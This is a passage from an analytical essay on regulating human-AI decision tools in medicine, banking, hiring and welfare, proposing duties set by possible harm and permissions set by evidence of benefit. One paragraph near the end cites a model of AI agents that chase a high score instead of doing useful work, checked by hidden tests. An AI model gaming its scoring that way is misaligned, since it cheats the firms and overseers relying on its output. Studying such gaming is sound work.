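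| Diagnosing fractures | Often within days | The few cases where even specialists disagree |

Hiring lacks quick, undisputed outcomes. Large employers make enough decisions to count, but a manager's rating of a new hire after a year depends partly on who the manager is. A tool that wrongly rejects good applicants could even have no recorded errors, because the employer never sees how those applicants would have performed.

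Failures are harder to count in sentencing. Suppose a judge gives a long sentence because a program predicts that the defendant will probably reoffend. The defendant can't commit burglaries from prison, so nobody can show that the prediction was wrong. If the judge releases the defendant, police may never discover a new offence, or may find one mainly because they patrol the defendant's neighbourhood heavily. Reoffending also doesn't prove that a shorter sentence was a mistake, since a sentence has to fit the crime as well as the risk. A count of failures would look precise, but it wouldn't measure whether the sentences were just.

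How well diagnostic tools meet the conditions depends on the disease. The fracture tools in English hospitals come closest, because a specialist later reports on the same X-ray and the hospital can count the fractures that both the first professional and the program missed. Breast screening meets the conditions more slowly, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. The dermatologist's clinic meets them for false alarms but mostly not for missed melanomas.

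Even with good outcome data, counting errors detects large declines much better than small ones. Suppose the dermatologist and the program together are supposed to err in 7% of cases, and a regulator raises the alarm at 25 or more errors in 250 cases with known outcomes. A team that still errs in 7% of cases would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time. A team that slipped to 9% would be no better than the program alone, but about two times in three it would not trigger the alarm. The banking test catches a model with 97% coverage far more often than this, because that model fails three times as often as it should. A regulator could use such a count to detect that a program has become dangerous, but would need many more cases to detect that a small gain has disappeared.

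## What the cases share, where they differ and what rule they support

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) recommends tighter rules for systems whose benefits are small or fragile. None of the regulators in these fields tightens its rules because a system's benefit is small, and their existing schemes adjust other things for other reasons.

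| Scheme | What it adjusts | What that depends on | Who must prove the claim | What happens when proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI judgment | Whether the State may use the system | Intrusion into private life, weighed against the aim and the safeguards | The State, which had to make the system open to checking but did not have to prove its effect | The court ended the use |
| EU AI Act | Testing, human oversight and monitoring | Risk of the product or purpose | The seller, often by its own assessment | The seller must correct or withdraw the system |
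| FDA draft on AI in drug submissions | Evidence | Model influence and decision consequence | The drug company | More evidence or controls, or a changed or abandoned use |
| SR 26-2 on bank models | Validation and monitoring | Exposure, purpose and inherent risk | The bank | Limits on use, mostly at the bank's discretion |
| FTC advertising doctrine | Evidence needed before advertising | The claim and the Pfizer factors | The advertiser | The seller must drop the claim |
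| German drug assessment | Price | Size and certainty of the added benefit | The drug company | The comparator's cost caps the price |
| FDA accelerated approval | Timing of the proof | A surrogate effect, then a confirmatory trial | The drug company | The FDA may withdraw approval |
| NICE early-use assessment | NHS use and funding | Plausible benefit and manageable risk | The seller | Research use only, or possible withdrawal |
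| Basel backtesting | Capital | Days with losses beyond the model's limit | The bank | A higher multiplier, possibly loss of approval |
| ETOPS | Distance from an airport | Engine shutdown rate and service record | The manufacturer and the airline | No extension, or a review if failures increase |

Where benefit counts in these schemes, it mostly determines what buyers pay for a product or whether they may use it. German insurers pay more for a better drug, and NICE lets hospitals buy software that plausibly helps. Regulators who set duties for everyday use look instead at possible harm or measured failures. This division makes sense because a small benefit is a reason to pay less for a product but doesn't make it dangerous.

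The company that profits usually has to supply the proof, but in the stricter schemes it doesn't choose the test. The German committee names the comparator, and the FAA sets the shutdown rate. Sellers under the AI Act and banks under SR 26-2 have more freedom to classify their own systems, which gives them a chance to avoid duties. Automatic consequences also seem to work better than those a regulator has to start. A bank's multiplier normally rises with its exceptions, while the FDA needed a proposal, a hearing and a decision to remove Makena. However, banks also get their evidence much faster.

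### A floor set by possible harm

The most defensible rule these cases support has two parts. The harm a system could cause determines a minimum set of duties, which no benefit can reduce. The evidence for the system's benefit then determines how widely and for how long people may use it.

To set the minimum, a regulator needs some way to describe possible harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss per decision into three factors:

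expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × severity of the harm

The last two factors are the better basis for the floor, because the seller's tests are supposed to establish the first. A program that can wrongly stop a family's benefit payment overnight should face a higher floor than one that drafts letters for a clerk to read before posting, even if both fail equally often. A wrongly stopped payment will probably hurt someone, whereas an error in a draft the clerk reads seldom will.

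Some duties in the floor concern rights, namely notice, a way to challenge decisions and compliance with discrimination law. Others concern safety, such as reporting incidents and having someone who can stop the system. Gaube and colleagues say that effective oversight must also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. Added review can lower accuracy, so the floor shouldn't require a second reader for every case unless tests show that one helps.

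The floor should also include a maximum rate of serious errors. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that no major AI framework states what failure rate is acceptable. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority first set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions of use. A statistical test would then have to show that the upper bound on the system's failure rate is below that figure. Choosing the figure is a value judgment, and this procedure leaves it to the public authority rather than the engineers who run the test.

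Their own test would not be enough for a human-AI team because it measures the model without its users. It makes small random changes to the model's inputs and estimates how often the output becomes wrong. It also assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve after a suitable transformation, which is not always true. A regulator would have to count the team's actual errors. If a team makes no serious errors in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 cases without a serious error put the limit at about one in 1,000. No trial is large enough for much rarer disasters, so the regulator has to rely on design rules and incident reports for those.

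### Terms set by the evidence for the gain

Above the floor, the regulator starts with the smallest plausible gain, which is the lower confidence limit of the share of errors that the team avoids. The comparator is whatever would otherwise make the decision, which may be the AI alone if the law allows it.

If the lower limit of the estimated benefit is below zero, the human-AI team may be doing harm, and the regulator should restrict the system to a study or a narrow set of cases. If the limit is above zero, people can use the system in the conditions that the evidence covers, meaning the tested software version, kinds of users, cases and workplaces. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly recommends measuring and reporting reliability, oversight burden and operating cost for a specific combination of people, AI and oversight policy.

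The size of the lower limit matters when someone wants to go beyond those conditions. A team that avoids at least 45% of errors can lose half its advantage in a new hospital and still do better than existing practice, while a team that avoids at least 6% has much less room for a loss. Small gains therefore justify more caution about new settings, and perhaps an earlier retest there, but not more human review where researchers have already confirmed the gains.

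This is the main difference from the proposal by Ferrario and colleagues, who treat small and fragile gains alike. They note that complementarity could require a minimum improvement, ε, but they keep the definition that accepts any improvement. Such a minimum would be useful here as a condition for entering untested settings.

Evidence also gets old, so each permission needs an expiry date. Software that changes every month should have a shorter permission than software that stays the same for years. Some events should trigger a new test before the permission expires, including a major update, a different population of cases, a different group of users or a rise in errors.

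An update should trigger a retest even if it clearly improves the AI. In the theory of Amin and colleagues, the team does better than both the person and the AI only while the precision of the AI's information stays below a threshold. Precision here is the inverse of the variance, so higher is better. Suppose the precision of common background knowledge is 1 and that of the person's own information is 2, and that the person overlooks a moderate overlap with the AI's information (0.5 in the model). The formulas then give these average squared errors:

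| Precision of the AI's information | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The team improves with each upgrade, but beyond a precision of 3 the AI does better alone. If the law requires a human decision, the upgrade helps, and the retest will show a larger gain. If it doesn't, the old comparison is no longer a reason to keep the person in every decision. A real example is the fact-checking team whose advantage nearly disappeared with a newer model.

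### Three invented systems

The systems below and all their figures are invented, and the periods are only suggestions. The intervals assume independent cases and equal groups with and without the system.

| | Wrist fracture tool | Prescription checker | Housing benefit adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Emergency doctors | Hospital pharmacists | Caseworkers |
| Errors without the system | 12% | 2.0% | 14% |
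| Errors with the system | 6% | 1.8% | 7% |
| Cases per group | 10,000 in 20 hospitals | 200,000 in 30 hospitals | 300 in one city office |
| Errors avoided (95% interval) | 45% to 54% | 6% to 14% | 18% to 70% |
| Scope | All similar hospitals, with cautious extension to new ones | Hospitals like those tested | The same office and the same types of application |
| Expiry | Three years | Three years | One year |

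The fracture tool's gain is large and stable, so hospitals can use it without ordering a second look at each X-ray beyond their normal practice. They should still count missed fractures, and a new version of the software should be tested on old images before it is used on patients. A children's hospital that wants to use a tool tested only on adults should start with a period of close monitoring.

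The prescription checker avoids two errors in every 1,000 orders, a small but well-established gain. A wrong dose can kill, so the minimum requirements are strict: hospitals must report serious errors and keep a pharmacist able to stop an order. The small size of the gain doesn't justify further requirements. Whether to use the checker is mostly for the hospital to decide. If it takes pharmacists thirty seconds per order, they spend about four hours for each error avoided, which seems reasonable for dangerous errors but excessive for trivial ones.

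The housing benefit adviser has a better lower limit than the prescription checker, 18% against 6%, but its evidence comes from one office, one version and perhaps a few unusually keen caseworkers. A confidence interval doesn't account for any of this, so the rule also has to include coverage. The office can keep using the adviser for a year while the seller organises a study elsewhere. About 300 applications per group would confirm a gain as large as the first one, but the seller should plan for about 1,400, enough to detect a gain half that size, because first studies often overestimate gains. Meanwhile, applicants need the same notice and right of appeal as they would if twenty good studies supported the system.

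### Whether a small benefit is a danger

A critic of the original proposal can fairly object that a small benefit harms no one, so people need no protection from it. The rule above is largely consistent with this objection, as the case of the prescription checker shows.

The objection is weaker when the benefit is small and uncertain. If a team's gain is 1 percentage point with an interval from −2 to 4, the system may be causing 20 additional errors in every 1,000 cases. The regulator would be responding to a possible harm that the average doesn't show. *AI in Public Decision‐Making* (2025), a framework for public administrators, includes a principle of harm–benefit asymmetry, which is usually understood to mean that causing a harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. Someone who accepts this principle should want more evidence before exposing people to that risk than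 they would if they considered only the average gain.

A system can also cause harms that its error rate doesn't include, such as lost privacy. SyRI intruded on every household in the neighbourhoods it covered. A small benefit may not justify such harms. That is a reason to refuse the system rather than add oversight, which would not make the benefit any larger.

### Reliance on systems that usually work

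The most serious objection is that a large and stable gain may lead people to stop checking, so lighter duties could arrive just as attention fades. Several recent models explain why even sensible people would do this.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a person who can either work out a case or accept the AI's answer. Accepting it is the better choice for that person if:

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort / (reward + penalty)

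The reward is what the person gets for a correct decision, and the penalty is what they lose for a wrong one. Suppose a worker gets 75% of cases right, with a reward of 8, a penalty of 6 and an effort cost of 1.3. The last term is 1.3/14, or about 9 percentage points, so the worker accepts the AI's answers once it is right about 66% of the time. Upgrading the AI from 65% to 66% accuracy would lead this worker to accept its answer in every case, and the accuracy of the decisions would fall from 75% to 66%.

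The accuracies and payoffs in this example come from an illustration in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their model also lets workers check the AI's work. With AI, workers who are good at checking become more valuable to their employer, but poor checkers can become less valuable, even though everyone acts rationally. An average gain can therefore hide a group of users who do worse with AI, so a regulator should ask for results by user as well as by type of case.

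Employers could pay people for accuracy, but this gets expensive when the AI rarely errs. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that a simple bonus for correct answers has to grow in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. More complicated bonuses based on accuracy also grow without limit as the error rate falls. In a simple version of their model, getting reviewers to catch half of the AI's errors takes a bonus of about 6 units per correct case if the AI errs in 9% of cases, and 50 units if it errs in 1%.

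Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and each catch earns 10 units, reviewers again catch half of the errors. The average cost is only 0.25 units per case, however accurate the AI is. In a hospital, the planted cases should be old ones, so that no patient's care depends on the answer.

An employer could also respond by keeping the decision with people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a 2020 model in which organisations may be right to do this, or even to hold back investment in the AI's reliability, so that people keep gathering information. That seems to give up too much if the AI makes far fewer mistakes. Experimental evidence also suggests a milder problem than the models do. Agarwal and colleagues found that the reduced effort in their fact-checking experiment made people's own judgments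 only slightly less precise, and that showing people the AI's full assessment was still the best policy for the cases they decided. But these were online participants doing a short task, and years of routine work may have a larger effect.

The regulator can meet much of this objection by choosing which duties to relax. A hospital with an excellent tool can do fewer second readings, but it should still plant errors for staff to catch and have staff work some days without the tool. These two duties should be minimum requirements wherever safety depends on people noticing the tool's failures or taking over from it.

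### Claims about time instead of accuracy

A seller could avoid a rule about accuracy gains by claiming that its program only saves time. The seller would advertise saving three minutes per application instead of better hiring, but recruiters would use the same scores in the same way.

The rule should therefore apply to any system that influences decisions, whatever its seller promises. A seller who claims that a system saves time has to show that it doesn't increase errors by more than a small margin. The Swedish mammography trial did this for interval cancers, with a margin of 20%. Showing this can require a large study. If the error rate is 7% with and without the system, the seller needs about 10,200 cases in each group, by the standard formula, to rule out an increase of 1 percentage point, or 2,600 to rule out 2 points.

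If the margin allows each new version an error rate up to 1 point higher than the last, five updates could each pass the test and together raise the error rate by 5 points. The comparison should always include the original practice, or at least a fixed error rate from before the program was introduced.

Once a seller has shown that errors stay within the margin, time savings are a legitimate benefit and can be a good reason to use the system, but not to lower the floor.

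### Who pays for the proof

Small organisations can't run trials with thousands of cases. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which designs rules that make companies prove compliance, acknowledges that such rules may raise the cost of entering a market and favour rich incumbents. This problem is acute for a rule that demands a narrow confidence interval, because precision depends so much on sample size.

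The seller should bear most of the cost, because it can spread the cost of one study over all its customers. A clinic would only have to show that its patients, users and software version resemble those in the study, and then watch for large problems. Small sellers could pool cases from several customers. Ten clinics contributing 300 cases each would supply 3,000 a year, enough to detect many useful gains but not the smallest. Public funding for shared studies would help too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends "evidence-generating policy" for the most advanced AI models, and the idea applies equally well to decision tools.

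Organisations can also use their checking time better. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents an algorithm that divides a fixed budget of human checks among tasks when nobody knows beforehand where the AI is reliable. It uses early results to direct checks to the tasks that most need them. A small office could monitor its system in a similar way, but it should also check some cases at random or correct for the uneven sampling, because a sample with too many difficult cases makes the system look worse than it is.

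Small companies will still be at some disadvantage, because a large competitor can pay for a full study at once. Exempting them from the floor would be worse, since their mistakes do just as much harm.

### Duties scaled to risk alone

A simpler rule would set only the floor and let risk determine all duties, as the AI Act largely does. Srivastava and Sah formalize this approach by looking for the level of automation that minimizes the sum of its direct cost, the cost of oversight and the expected loss. That level falls as failures become more likely or more severe. Decision quality enters only through the expected loss, so the model has no separate term for improving on existing practice.

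Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They calculate that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. These figures are very rough because they rely on a 98% chance of failure per release, which they infer from the one loss that occurred, and a single disaster can't show how often releases fail. But the example does show why the floor should ignore benefits, since the firm would have needed a way to stop the software however profitable it normally was.

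A rule based only on risk fails to distinguish a useful system from a useless one if both are equally risky. *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk* (2024) criticises the AI Act for ignoring benefits, which could hold back new technology while failing to protect the public. The failure to protect the public matters more here, because patients exposed to the risks of a program that doesn't help them are badly served even if the seller has met every duty.

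Critics also attack the risk-based approach from the other side. Leufer and Hidvegi argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the AI Act protects human rights less effectively because it moves away from the rights-based approach of EU data protection law. A rule that also weighed benefits against rights would strengthen their objection. The combined rule avoids this only if lawmakers keep rights as a minimum that benefits cannot override, and companies with impressive trial results will probably press them not to.

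### Liability after harm

Another option is to let companies sell products without requiring trials first, and make them pay for any harm the products cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to test its product.

Most errors made by a human-AI team look like ordinary errors. Suppose a program raises a clinic's rate of wrong diagnoses from 7% to 9%. Of every nine misdiagnosed patients, about two would have been diagnosed correctly without the program, but nobody can tell which two. Each patient has only a 22% chance of being one of them. A court that requires each patient to show that the program more likely than not caused the error would reject all nine claims, even though the program does harm.

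Liability works better for large, visible failures like Knight Capital's, and it works better alongside rules set in advance. Levy and Perl expect a publicly fixed failure rate to directly affect civil liability and shift responsibility towards developers. A court could compare a system's record with that rate. Companies might then use the certificate as a defence against claims, so it should cover only the version and conditions tested.

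Firms also have their own reasons to check AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents sometimes pursue a high score instead of useful work. The owners can buy verification, such as hidden tests for software, and they don't necessarily buy too little. If all firms verified more, production and wages would rise, which would lower the return each owner expected. But the model also implies that moving a little money from AI capacity to verification would reduce people's expected losses. So even firms that check a good deal may deploy too much AI for the checking they do.

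### The same duties for everyone

Uniform duties are easy to understand and hard to game, and they do not require anyone to estimate a benefit or argue about a threshold. They are clearly the right choice for basic rights such as notice and appeal.

They work badly for human review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of AI output persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. If ten people can each review 60 cases a day properly, they can handle 600. If a law requires them to review 1,200, they have half the time for each, including the few cases where their judgment would have changed the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative in which people stay "over the loop", setting a system's objectives and reviewing its overall performance. This suits the fracture tool quite well, but a caseworker still needs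 to decide each application handled by the housing benefit adviser.

Regulators have much more to do under the combined rule than under uniform duties, because they must choose comparators, judge studies and keep the thresholds current. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to change both a threshold's value and the metric it uses. A new metric would be needed if, for example, companies learned to lower their measured error rates without making better decisions. A regulator without the staff for this work would do better to enforce the floor properly and leave the finer adjustments until it can check the evidence behind them.
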